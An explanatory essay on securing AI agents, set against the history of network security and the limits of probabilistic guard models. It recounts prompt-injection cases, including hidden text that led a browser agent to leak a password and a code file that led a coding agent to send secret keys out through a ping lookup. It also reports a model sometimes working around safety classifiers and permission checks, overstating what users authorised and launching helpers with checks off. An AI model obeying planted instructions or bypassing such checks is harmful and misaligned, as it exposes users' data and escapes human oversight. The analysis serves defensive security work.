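# Retrofitting computer security for AI agents, compared with the move to networked computing

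## What existing security systems assume, and what an AI agent does differently

Computer security controls who may use or change a computer and the information in it. Most machines rely on a few old mechanisms: logins, permissions attached to each account, an operating system that checks requests against those permissions, and digital credentials that programs use instead of passwords to connect to services elsewhere. The designers of these mechanisms had two kinds of user in mind, a person at a keyboard and a program whose code somebody had already written. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly uses a language model to choose its next action, then carries out that action with tools such as a file system, a web browser or a mail account. It acts for a person but is not that person, and nobody has written down in advance what it will do.

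### The errand as an ordinary program does it

Suppose an employee wants a text file containing every mention of a product launch in her recent email. She logs in to her laptop, opens a mail program, types a search and clicks "export". The mail is stored on a remote server.

The laptop first has to establish who she is by verifying her password. This is authentication, which means checking who or what is making a request. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose vocabulary the field still uses, compares this to a guard at a door who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. Once her password matches, the laptop labels everything she runs with the identifier of a principal, which is a person, program or organisation to which a system assigns an identity and permissions. Her account is one principal,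 and the account that runs a nightly backup is another. In Saltzer and Schroeder's scheme, the principal is accountable for whatever the labelled programs do.

Next, the mail program starts. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, every process (a running program) carries numeric user IDs, which the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses to determine what the process may access. A process that starts another passes on copies of its IDs, so the mail program has all of her rights. It could delete her photographs as easily as it saves her search, and the IDs don't distinguish what she does from what the program does for her.

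When she clicks "export", the program sends the kernel a request to create a file. Authorization means deciding whether an authenticated principal may do what it requests. In this case, the kernel lets her write to her own folder but not to a colleague's. A reference monitor is a component that checks every request against a policy and that no request can bypass. Here, the reference monitor is the kernel's file-permission check. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of a control from a US government security catalogue, requires a reference monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

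The reference monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. The definition in the *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes hardware and firmware as well as software. The kernel is part of the base because a flaw that let any process change its own user ID would make every file permission worthless. The mail program is outside it because the colleague's folder stays protected even if that program crashes or misbehaves.

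The mail server cannot rely on the laptop's user IDs, so it needs another kind of proof. Older applications stored the user's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2025), a draft revision of the standard that replaced this practice, describes a different exchange. The program requests access, and the employee logs in directly to an authorization server and approves the request. The program then receives a grant and exchanges it for an access token, a digital credential, usually short-lived, that specifies what its holder may do. It presents the token to the mail server, which validates it and responds. A token with read-only scope, for example, lets the program search her mail but not delete any. It matters a great deal for agents that the authorization server evaluates the policy when it issues the token, and that the mail server then only has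 to check that the token is valid.

Two more ideas limit the damage when something goes wrong. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs, such as a read-only token for a search program. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. Android, for example, prevents each app from accessing other apps' files, even though one person owns the phone.

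These checks establish who is making a request and whether that account is permitted to make it, but not why. With ordinary software, this omission is mostly reasonable. The mail program writes a file because the employee clicked a button and a developer wrote code that connects the button to the file. That code existed before she logged in, and her employer could have inspected it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, similarly points out that an Android developer can present an app's permissions at installation because the app performs a fixed set of tasks.

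### The errand as an agent does it

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses almost this errand as its example of agent work: find mentions of an event in recent email, summarise what happened, and save the summary to a text file. Two pieces of software now share the job. The language model takes in text and produces text. Ordinary code around the model, which Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models) calls the harness, supplies file access, runs commands, asks for permission and keeps the cycle going.

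Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the Internet's technical standards, break that cycle into six steps:

1. A user or another program gives the agent a task.
2. The agent sends the model its context, which can include the task, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps.
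3. The model returns output that selects a tool.
4. The agent makes a tool call, a request to act outside the model, such as reading a file, sending a message or running a command.
5. The tool returns a result. The agent may add it to the context, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.
6. Once the loop reaches its exit condition, the agent may report back.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in a commercial coding agent. The loop runs until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call, so the model's output also determines when the loop ends.

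With an AI agent, the employee's request replaces the mail program's search-and-export code, and nobody can tell from the request alone which files and services the task will require. "Recent" might mean a week or a year, and the useful details might be in an attachment or behind a link. As Christodorescu and colleagues put it, "there is no app developer and there is no app", only a request in ordinary language that can change as the conversation goes on. This leaves no developer to write the permission list and no code for a reviewer to check it against.

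Conventional systems keep instructions and data apart at a low level. For example, an operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so that data arriving from outside does not run as code. A language model, however, receives the employee's request and the text of her emails as one stream. This allows prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* describes a test of Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the company Perplexity. The testers posted a Reddit comment in white text on a white background and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent generated a temporary password for the simulated victim's Perplexity account and shared it with the attacker. Anyone who can email the employee can likewise put text into her agent's context.

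An agent sometimes needs to follow instructions it finds while working. It learns to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, and users often want it to follow a lead they did not mention. Web browsers also run code from strangers, but they manage the risk because they usually know which address a script came from and can confine it accordingly. Christodorescu and colleagues find that in current agents the source of an instruction is hard to establish, and that confinement is either unavailable or depends on the model's training to rank some instructions above others.

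The model samples its output from a probability distribution, so no written rule determines what it will do on a given input. Given the same request twice, it may search for the product's name the first time and for the launch date the second. A reviewer who reads the harness's code learns which tools are available but very little about which ones the model will pick.

This raises the question of whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base. A designer who relies on the model to refuse dangerous requests has put it there, intentionally or not. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that many systems are built this way, so their guarantees depend on a component that behaves as intended only with some probability. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that designers instead treat the model as untrusted, just as an operating system treats a process. *AgentKernel* (2026),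 a design for an agent operating system, does this by leaving the agent, its model and its application code outside the trusted computing base. But treating a process as untrusted has traditionally meant protecting one user from another. The employee's agent runs with her own rights, so that protection does not keep it from her files.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a code file contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them, reading secret keys from a configuration file and then running "ping", a command that tests whether another computer responds. Ping looks up a named machine's address before contacting it, and the attacker had arranged for that lookup to carry the stolen keys. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but ping was exempt. The operating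 system didn't block the attack either, because the developer's account had permission to read the file and run ping.

A reference monitor can work as designed and still miss an attack, because it checks file reads and network lookups, which look the same whether they serve the user or an attacker. The problem is worse with agents that operate a screen, because their tools are clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write a security policy at that level.

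Part of the difficulty at the mail server is timing. Suppose the employee approves a token for reading and sending mail at nine o'clock, and at five past nine the agent reads a hostile message. The token is still valid, and the server can confirm that it is genuine, unexpired and broad enough in scope. But those checks can't show whether a request stems from the employee's instructions or from the hostile message.

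It may also be unclear whose request the server has received. The standard vocabulary of identity assumes a person. NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines defines a login as a session between "a person and a system". It notes that a "subject" can in general be a device or a piece of software, but restricts the word in these guidelines to natural persons. An agent that works through the night on its user's token meets the server's requirements even though nobody is at the keyboard. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the agent's principal as composite and delegated, meaning that one party acts on authority that comes from another.

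Finally, the result goes back into the context and the loop repeats. A check that looks at one access at a time can miss harm that comes only from combining them. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential message and to email a customer, but putting the message's contents in that email is a leak. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* locates the threat in this combination of actions rather than in any one of them.

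### The analogy and the question

Manufacturers designed early personal computers for one person at one desk. When owners connected them to networks, engineers had to retrofit them, which means adding security to a system already in use while keeping most of what depends on it working. Agents may require a similar retrofit, because developers are connecting them to accounts, files and browsers whose protections weren't designed for agents. Steve Newman's version of this idea, in the Second Thoughts essay, is a comparison with Windows 95.

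The question is which parts of existing security systems engineers can adapt to agents, which they must replace, and which have no known solution. The parts are identity, delegation (giving another principal limited authority to act for you under its own identity), permissions, enforcement, the separation of instructions from data, and approval and recovery. A part is adaptable if its current mechanism, with new settings or extra fields, still gives the protection people relied on it for. It needs replacing if the current mechanism can't do this but someone knows how to build a different one that can. It has no known solution if no design yet gives a dependable guarantee without an unacceptable loss of usefulness.

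People working on these parts already give different answers. Kasselman and colleagues propose no new protocols and aim to show how far existing identity and authorization standards can be applied to agents. NIST has not committed to an answer. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*, the agency's Ryan Galluzzo said it is exploring whether OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, could be adapted to agents or whether new frameworks will be needed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is much less hopeful about separating instructions from data inside a model, which it lists as an open research problem, adding "if attainable".

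## How computers designed before the Internet were made safe for networked use

MS-DOS, the operating system Microsoft released for the IBM PC in 1981, let every program read or change everything on the machine. As Hooked on Mnemonics' security blog post *Agentic AI Security* describes, the processor mode it used kept program code, data and the table that directs the processor when a device needs attention in one memory, and any instruction could overwrite any part of it. The disk format recorded no owner for a file, so the system had nothing to check a request against. This was a reasonable design for a desktop machine with no network connection and software that came on floppy disks, because the person harmed by a bad program had usually chosen to run it.

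Microsoft kept much of this design in Windows 95. It gave some programs separate memory, but left important system memory writable and every file open to every program. Developers relied on that access, and Second Thoughts estimates that removing it would have broken thousands of programs. Microsoft and the antivirus companies instead countered viruses' techniques one at a time. Early viruses added their code to the end of a program file, so antivirus software checked for files that had grown. The "Chernobyl" virus then hid its code in unused gaps inside the file, which left the length unchanged.

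The larger Unix machines that made up the early Internet had accounts and file permissions, but they trusted each other and the wires between them. People logged in to distant machines with a program called telnet, which, according to Linux Journal's *ssh*, sent passwords across the network unencrypted, so anyone listening on the line could record them. Two other tools, rlogin and rsh, often required no password. A user could list trusted combinations of machine and login name, and the receiving computer then let in anyone who appeared to match one.

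### The theory came first

Engineers understood these weaknesses long before they fixed them. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware) records that a US defence research agency set up a task force in October 1967 to protect classified information on shared computers. Five years later, the Air Force commissioned a panel to find out how people with different security clearances could use the same machine. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), found that manufacturers had planned only for a "benign environment", in which a breach of the rules was an accident. It concluded that if security was not designed into a system from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit".

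The panel supported this by assessing GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system, against three requirements it introduced for a reference monitor. The monitor must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to test completely, requirements the US government's catalogue still uses. In GCOS III, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own part of memory. But programs had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write files, and the supervisor mostly ran with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself was considered the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

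The military had hired "tiger teams" to break into its systems, and every team the panel knew of had succeeded. Patching the holes a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. The panel also warned that networked computers accepted each other's messages on the unproven assumption that the sender was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise all of them.

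Saltzer and Schroeder turned the experience of the period into eight design principles in 1975. Least privilege is the best known. Three others matter for the history that follows:

- Fail-safe defaults: the system refuses access unless a rule allows it. A mistake then tends to block something legitimate, which somebody notices and reports.
- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object, which requires a foolproof way to identify where each request came from.
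- Psychological acceptability: the protection is easy enough that people use it correctly by habit.

MS-DOS, released six years later, followed none of these principles in how it handled files. Money is a better explanation than ignorance, since the principles were already in print. Anderson's panel thought that secure shared systems might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified computers by 20 to 40 percent, because the Air Force was paying for separate machines and for clearing every user to the highest level. Home computer buyers had no such expenses to reduce, and for them protection meant less memory, slower computers and programs that no longer ran.

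### The worms

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without help. The Internet then had about 60,000 computers. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, describes four ways in:

- It sent the "finger" service, which reports who is logged in, more input than the service had room for, and so overwrote the neighbouring memory and took control.
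- It gave the mail program commands where an address should have been, through a debugging option that many administrators left on.
- It encrypted dictionary words and compared the results with a password file that anyone could read. Some sites reported that this quickly broke more than half of their passwords.
- It followed the lists of trusted machines from one computer to the next, with no password needed.

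Fifteen years later, Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* cited estimates that the worm had reached 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10 percent of the network. Programmers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures within twelve hours. After another break-in later that month, the Pentagon's research agency founded CERT, a centre to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

By 2003 every modern version of Unix could address one of the four weaknesses by keeping its encrypted passwords in a file that only administrators could read. Users still typed the same password at the same prompt, so they had no reason to notice the change. In 1991 Spafford thought that defeating attacks on another weakness, the trusted-machine lists, required removing the mechanism, and he suggested Kerberos, a login system whose keys expire, as a possible replacement. In 2003 he found that many systems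 still offered the lists and that users still turned them on because they saved typing.

Worms regularly caused losses once homes and offices were online. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls a new worm every few months, from Melissa in 1999 to Sasser in 2004, and cites an estimate of more than $250 billion in losses over those years, in 2025 dollars. Any such total depends heavily on how lost working time is priced. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. Healey's employer, an investment bank, disconnected from the Internet for a week to patch.

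Well over 95 percent of the viruses and worms reported in 2003 attacked Microsoft products. Microsoft's market share partly explains this, but Spafford also blamed design choices and poor software quality. By then, Microsoft's customers were paying for protection that had not come with the PC.

### Protection around the old system

The easiest way to protect old machines was to install a firewall, which sits between an organisation's network and the outside and blocks connections according to rules. One firewall could protect hundreds of machines without changes to their software, and organisations adopted firewalls widely during the 1990s.

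Anderson's panel had already pointed out that this kind of defence, which surrounds a system and its users with a barrier, does nothing about a hostile user inside it. Ylonen (1996), in *SSH*, added that an attacker could take over a connection the firewall had let through and use it to attack the machines behind the firewall.

Tatu Ylonen wrote SSH, short for "secure shell", after somebody recorded passwords on his university's network. He released it in July 1995 as a replacement for telnet, rlogin and rsh. It treats the whole network as hostile. In the original version, a connection worked like this:

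1. The user's program contacts the server, which sends two public keys. One identifies the machine permanently, and the other changes every hour.
2. The program compares the permanent key with the one it has on record for that machine.
3. It invents a random session key, encrypts it with both public keys and sends it back. Only the real server can decrypt it.
4. Both sides encrypt everything from then on, and the user logs in, with an ordinary password if she likes.

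Step 2 has a gap on the first connection. No public directory of machine keys existed, so SSH normally accepted whatever key arrived and remembered it. An attacker who intercepted that connection could pose as the server. Ylonen accepted the risk because accepting unknown keys made SSH "usable in practice in most environments", but he let cautious sites refuse unknown machines. He also kept the old trusted-machine lists as an option, but required the calling machine to prove its identity with a key.

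SSH took about five years to become normal practice. Rosasco and Larochelle (2003), in *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets*, cite around 20,000 users at the end of 1995 and two million at the end of 2000. SSH then also needed a retrofit, because the first version of its protocol had cryptographic flaws. Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *ScanSSH*, scanned more than two million random Internet addresses every month. They found that the share of SSH servers that supported version 2 rose from about 15 percent in July 2000 to almost 50 percent in June 2001. Nearly all of that growth came from servers that supported both versions. The share that had dropped version 1 rose only from 7 to 10 percent.

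The web went through a similar change more slowly. Netscape released SSL in 1995 so that people could send card numbers to online shops, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published its successor, TLS, in 1999. TLS encrypts the traffic between browser and website. The site also presents a certificate, which is a statement that its key belongs to that web address, signed by an organisation the browser already trusts. Web pages need little or no change to work over TLS.

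Browsers supported encrypted connections from the beginning, but certificates cost money and site owners had to renew them by hand, so for years most sites encrypted only their login and payment pages. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free certificates automatically in late 2015. In July 2018, Google's Chrome started labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure". By Let's Encrypt's count, 58 percent of page loads were encrypted in mid-2017 and 81 percent in early 2020. The cryptography was about as old as SSH's but took about twenty years longer to become the norm.

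Neither SSH nor TLS makes the computer at the far end safer. If a program on the employee's laptop can read all her files, it can also send them to a thief over an encrypted connection.

### A new core that ran the old programs

Fixing the weakness inside the PC required a different operating system, and Microsoft had released one, Windows NT, in 1993, two years before Windows 95. Windows NT gave each program its own memory. On disks in its new format, it also recorded who could use each file, and the kernel checked requests against those records. As Second Thoughts points out, secure operating system designs were a mature science by 1995, and the hard part was moving everybody to them. According to the essay, the same is not true of language models.

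NT ran many old DOS programs inside a simulated PC, where each program could run as if it had full control of the machine while the kernel handled its real requests. Programs that had to control the hardware directly, as many games did, failed. NT also required about 12 megabytes of memory, while Windows 95 could start in 4, and memory was expensive. Microsoft therefore sold NT to businesses and the DOS-based line to homes until Windows XP brought both groups onto the NT core in October 2001. The move took eight years from NT's first release, and longer counting the time owners took to replace their old PCs.

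Apple made the same kind of change in 2001, when it put the Macintosh on a Unix core and ran older programs in a compartment called Classic. It dropped Classic from its 2007 release. Microsoft supported old software for much longer, which was a large part of its appeal to companies.

Compatibility with older programs also weakened the new core once people had it. Many of these programs were built to write to system folders, and Windows XP by default gave administrator rights to the accounts that home users created during installation. The kernel acted as a reference monitor of sorts and checked each request, but these accounts were permitted to do nearly anything, which defeated least privilege. Microsoft did not seriously address this until it added permission prompts in Windows Vista in 2007.

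A better architecture also did not fix careless code. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent all Microsoft staff a memo, *Trustworthy Computing*, telling them to put security ahead of new features. Healey, drawing on a history by Scott Shapiro, writes that 8,500 employees stopped work on Windows features for two months while security engineers retrained the company's staff. The Slammer and Blaster worms both struck the following year. Microsoft had published the patch for Slammer's flaw six months before the worm appeared, but many machines did not have it.

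Windows XP had always included a firewall, but it was normally off. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned it on by default, so PCs refused unsolicited network connections unless a rule allowed them. This change applied the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder had described 29 years earlier. The update also added support for no-execute memory. Some programs stopped working until users added an exception, and some companies postponed the update for that reason.

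Healey's list of the worms that shaped the period ends with Sasser, in spring 2004, and he credits Microsoft's changes with making computers less vulnerable in general. The timing fits his explanation, though criminals were also turning to quieter and more profitable intrusions. Worms did not disappear, and in 2017 WannaCry spread between Windows machines through a flaw in their file-sharing service. MalwareTech, whose author stopped WannaCry's ransomware component, estimates that the worm reached between 3 and 16 million computers.

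### A new layer with stricter rules

On the web, and later on phones, engineers kept the operating system's rules and built a new environment on top with tighter rules. They first asked whom the new rules should apply to, because Unix and Windows NT protect users from each other, and that is little help when a web browser runs code from hundreds of strangers a day with one user's rights.

Netscape faced this problem in 1995, when it added JavaScript, which lets web pages run code, to its browser. It responded with the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one origin from reading pages from another. A page's origin is the combination of its protocol, host name and port number. If the employee has her webmail open in one tab and a news site in another, a script on the news site cannot read her mail. The policy in effect made each website a principal, a status only the user had held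 before.

The same-origin policy had to work with existing web pages, which routinely linked to other sites, displayed their images and submitted forms to them. Browsers therefore continued to allow those requests and only stopped the page from reading the replies. They also attached the user's login cookies to the requests, so a hostile page could make the browser submit a form to the user's bank, and the bank would treat it as coming from the logged-in customer. For years each website had to defend itself by hiding secret values in its forms. Chrome did not begin withholding cookies from many such requests by default until 2020, about 25 years after the original rule, and the change still broke some sites.

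Phones had fewer compatibility constraints than PCs because no one expected them to run Windows programs. Google built Android, which reached the market in 2008, on the Linux kernel and its numeric user IDs. Android assigns each app its own ID, as if it were a separate user, instead of running every app under the owner's ID. Linux's existing file checks keep the apps apart, so very little of the enforcement code was new. An app must request permission to use the camera or the contact list.

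Android soon had to support old apps of its own. Its first versions listed all of an app's permissions at installation, and the user had to accept them all or go without the app. Android 6, released in 2015, instead asked when an app first needed something sensitive, and let the user refuse. Apps written for earlier versions kept the all-or-nothing system, so developers could avoid the new prompts by not updating their apps. Google stopped this in 2018 by requiring new apps and updates in its store to target a recent version of Android.

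Anderson's panel had anticipated the principle behind this. It judged that a secure database service was possible on the flawed Honeywell machines if users could only submit queries, not write programs, and if trustworthy people built the service. Flaws in the underlying system matter less when the layer above offers fewer ways to reach them. Separating apps makes a phone less flexible, because the separation holds even when the owner does not want it.

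### Repairs that remain partial

Ylonen's 1996 paper lists two threats that SSH worked around but did not remove. An attacker could make the Internet's name servers return false addresses, and "anyone in the world" could redirect traffic by reconfiguring its routes. SSH used cryptography to check information from the network instead of trusting it. The name servers and routing system stayed as they were, and engineers have been trying to fix them ever since.

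The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as a bank's web address into the numeric address of a machine. A computer normally asks a resolver, a server often run by its Internet provider, and the resolver asks the servers responsible for the name. DNS originally had no reliable way to tell a real answer from a forged one. DNSSEC, a later extension, adds digital signatures. The bank signs its records, the operator of ".com" vouches for the bank's key, and the operator of the root, the top of the system, vouches for the key of ".com".

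The Internet Engineering Task Force published the first DNSSEC standard in 1997, found it unworkable on a large scale, and replaced it in 2005. Operators signed the DNS root in 2010. In the mid-2020s, roughly a third of Internet users were behind resolvers that checked signatures, but only about one in twenty ".com" names was signed. Domain owners have little incentive to sign. Signing helps only visitors whose resolvers check signatures, and a mistake with the keys can make the site unreachable for those visitors. TLS already stops most impostors, since a forged address leads to a server without the right certificate.

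Routing is even harder to secure. The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can deliver to. The neighbours generally accept these announcements and pass them on. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecom company tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a false route. The announcement leaked abroad, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and stopped there.

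The repair has two parts. The first, standardised in 2012, lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record. By May 2024 such records covered about half of the routes on the Internet. They would have exposed the false YouTube route, which named the wrong network as its source, but they do not catch an attacker who names the right source and lies about the path to it. The second part, a 2017 standard called BGPsec, addresses this by having each network along a path sign the announcement, but almost nobody uses it.

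### What made a retrofit succeed or stall

SSH replaced telnet, but the secure alternatives to FTP, the standard way of transferring files, gained little use in the same years. Rosasco and Larochelle's comparison of the two cases is unusually clean because both old tools exposed passwords and many of the same administrators ran both.

SSH worked like the tools it replaced, and it also automated the settings that people running graphical programs on a distant machine had been adjusting by hand for every session. Secure file transfer brought no comparable convenience, and it came in several versions that often did not work together. Administrators also had a stronger incentive to install SSH. A stolen telnet password could give an intruder a route to the whole machine, which the administrator would then have to repair, while a stolen FTP password often hurt only its owner. Export rules and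 a patent on the encryption method held SSH back at first, but it spread more easily as those restrictions fell away.

RFC Editor's *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a 2008 document from the Internet standards community, lists meeting a real need, incremental deployability and freely available code among the basic factors in a protocol's success. Incremental deployability means that the first people to adopt a change benefit before everyone else has adopted it. This early benefit distinguishes the changes that were adopted quickly from those adopted slowly better than technical difficulty does.

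| Change | Time taken | Who had to act before one adopter gained |
|---|---|---|
| SSH | 1995 to about 2000 | One server's administrator and its users |
| TLS on the web | 1995 to about 2020 | One website, since browsers were ready |
| Windows NT core | 1993 to 2001 for home PCs | Microsoft, then the PC's owner |
| Android run-time permissions | 2015 to 2018 | Google, then each app's developer |
| DNSSEC | 1997, still partial | The domain's owner, the operators above it and the visitor's resolver |
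| Signed route origins | 2012, about half of routes by 2024 | The address holder and the networks that filter |
| BGPsec | 2017, almost unused | Every network along a path |

TLS does not fit neatly into the table. A website could adopt it on its own in 1995, but most did not, because the owner bore the cost and visitors got most of the benefit. Adoption accelerated after one organisation made certificates free and a browser maker began visibly penalising sites that did not use TLS. Microsoft, with its firewall, and Google, with its app store, could similarly change a default for hundreds of millions of people, but no company has that power over the world's routers.

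Anderson's warning about retrofits therefore holds up well for the inside of a computer and less well for the connections between computers. Microsoft replaced Windows 95 rather than securing it, and spent years making the replacement compatible with old programs. Connections could be secured without changing the underlying network, by replacing Telnet with SSH and adding TLS to web traffic, because neither protocol needed that network to be trustworthy.

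Even a successful change reaches only machines that someone still maintains. When Provos and Honeyman scanned the University of Michigan in February 2001, 90 percent of its SSH servers had known security flaws. They sent lists of the affected machines to the administrators, but the figure took two months to fall below 20 percent. In January 2026, TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks* (2026) reported that about 800,000 Telnet servers were still reachable over the Internet, many of them probably old household and industrial devices. Attackers were exploiting a login flaw that had been in one Telnet server program since 2015. GreyNoise's *The Day the telnet Died* (2026) reports that Telnet traffic across its sensors fell on 14 January from about 74,000 sessions an hour to about 11,000 within two hours. A fall that abrupt points to a change somewhere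 in the network, since the owners of 800,000 neglected devices are unlikely to have all switched them off at once.

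## What changes when a security decision depends on a probabilistic model

If the kernel on the employee's laptop blocks a program from opening a file today, it will block the same request tomorrow, and an engineer can read the code to find out why. Some agent products leave decisions like this to a language model. The agent itself may have to recognise that an email contains an attacker's instructions, or a second model may check each tool call and allow or block it.

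### Three things "probabilistic" can mean

People who call a model probabilistic often conflate three properties: its output involves a random draw, nobody has specified what it will do, and an attacker can change its decision by choosing the text it reads. Engineers can remove the random draw fairly easily, but the other two properties remain.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. Suppose a guard model reads a tool call that would forward the employee's mail to a stranger, and gives "block" a probability of 99 percent and "allow" 1 percent. If the agent made that call a hundred times, the guard would let it through once on average. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the guard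 answers "block" except in rare cases where rounding differences between runs change the result.

Steinder and Franke (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that operating systems and cloud platforms both assume that a program gives the same output for the same input. Engineers try to eliminate or control sources of unpredictability, such as the order in which a computer runs competing tasks or the time a network message takes. Developers can therefore replay a failure to study it, and analyse a program's requests to the kernel before running it.

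Setting the temperature to zero makes a guard model's decisions replayable but no easier to analyze. File permissions follow a written rule that an engineer can compare with the kernel's code. Nobody has a comparable rule for which tool calls a guard model will block. Only its billions of parameters describe it completely, so the practical way to learn how it will respond to a tool call is to run it on that call. It might block "forward these messages" and allow "send a copy of these messages", and a tester who tried only the first wording would not discover that the second gets through.

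An attacker can search for wordings that get past the guard model. Running the model at temperature zero even helps the attacker, because a message that got past it in testing will do so again under the same conditions.

Randomness alone does not weaken security. SSH picks its session keys at random, and an attacker guessing a 128-bit key has a 1 in 2^128 chance per guess, however skilled he is. The designers know these odds because they chose the distribution. A guard model's 1 percent failure rate, by contrast, is an average over whatever inputs someone happened to test.

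### A memory protection that works 99 percent of the time

Engineers build on a trusted computing base because attackers are not supposed to be able to influence it. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of the no-execute bit, the processor feature that stops data in memory from running as code. They ask the reader to imagine building memory protection on a bit that worked only some of the time. They argue that training a model never to do something gives only this kind of statistical assurance.

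They give three reasons why a probabilistic trusted computing base undermines the usual guarantees:

- A guard that correctly refuses 99 percent of unauthorised requests leaves 1 percent for an attacker to exploit.
- Engineers can formally verify some conventional components, which means proving mathematically that the code obeys its policy. Nobody can prove that a language model always will.
- A conventional processor has a fixed set of instructions with clear boundaries. A model converts text into positions in a continuous space, and an attacker can use search and optimisation to find text that looks harmless but leads to a violation.

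The argument from proof is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone has verified the kernels in everyday use either. The argument from search matters most, because an attacker can search for inputs that make the model fail instead of waiting for the 1 percent of cases where it fails by chance.

Some hardware defenses are also probabilistic. Arm's memory tagging, which some recent phones use, gives each block of memory and each pointer (the address a program uses to reach memory) a four-bit tag, and allows access only when the two match. A stray pointer with a random tag gets through one time in sixteen, and better-crafted input does not improve those odds unless the attacker learns the tags. The defense is still worth having because a wrong guess can crash the program, which stops the attack and alerts the developer. A failed prompt injection, by contrast, usually has no consequence for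 the attacker beyond an ignored email.

Christodorescu and colleagues recommend checking a model's decisions against fixed information from outside the model. SkillFence, an earlier system for voice assistants, used the owner's browsing history and installed apps to correct mistakes in what the assistant understood. This works when such information exists, but there may be very little for an errand the employee has just thought of. Christodorescu and colleagues call it "a challenging—perhaps impossible—task" to build provable defences on a probabilistic base.

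### What a small failure rate adds up to

If a guard fails on 1 percent of attacks and the attempts are independent, it stops all of *n* attempts with probability 0.99^*n*. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 63 percent after 100 attempts and over 99 percent after 500. The same formula works for better guards, with a higher number in place of 0.99.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
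|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

If a guard fails a tenth as often, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a serious obstacle if each attempt takes a phone call, but a minor one if it takes an email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can also send the same message to a thousand inboxes. If the guard fails 0.1 percent of the time, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of compromising at least one of the agents that read it.

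Agents can cause harm by accident, without an attacker. If a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is a harmful error, the company has 20 harmful errors a day. Each agent makes such an error only about once every 50 days, so an employee who watches one agent may reasonably think it reliable. The company's losses depend on whether the errors are misfiled notes or deleted customer records. Steinder and Franke observe that no existing operating system sorts operations by whether they are reversible.

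The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but a plausible one. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the new model, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored completions, and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task. The figure supports the order of magnitude at most, because a completion is not quite the same as an action and not every workaround does damage.

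### When failures come in clusters

The formula assumes that agents fail independently, but real agents rarely do. When accidental errors are correlated, the average number stays the same, but the errors cluster. If all 1,000 agents made the same mistake once every 50 days, the company would still average 20 errors a day, but it would see none for 49 days and 1,000 on the 50th. A faulty model update could cause this, as could a confusing change to a website that all the agents use. Procedures that can handle 20 errors a day might not be able to handle 1,000 at once.

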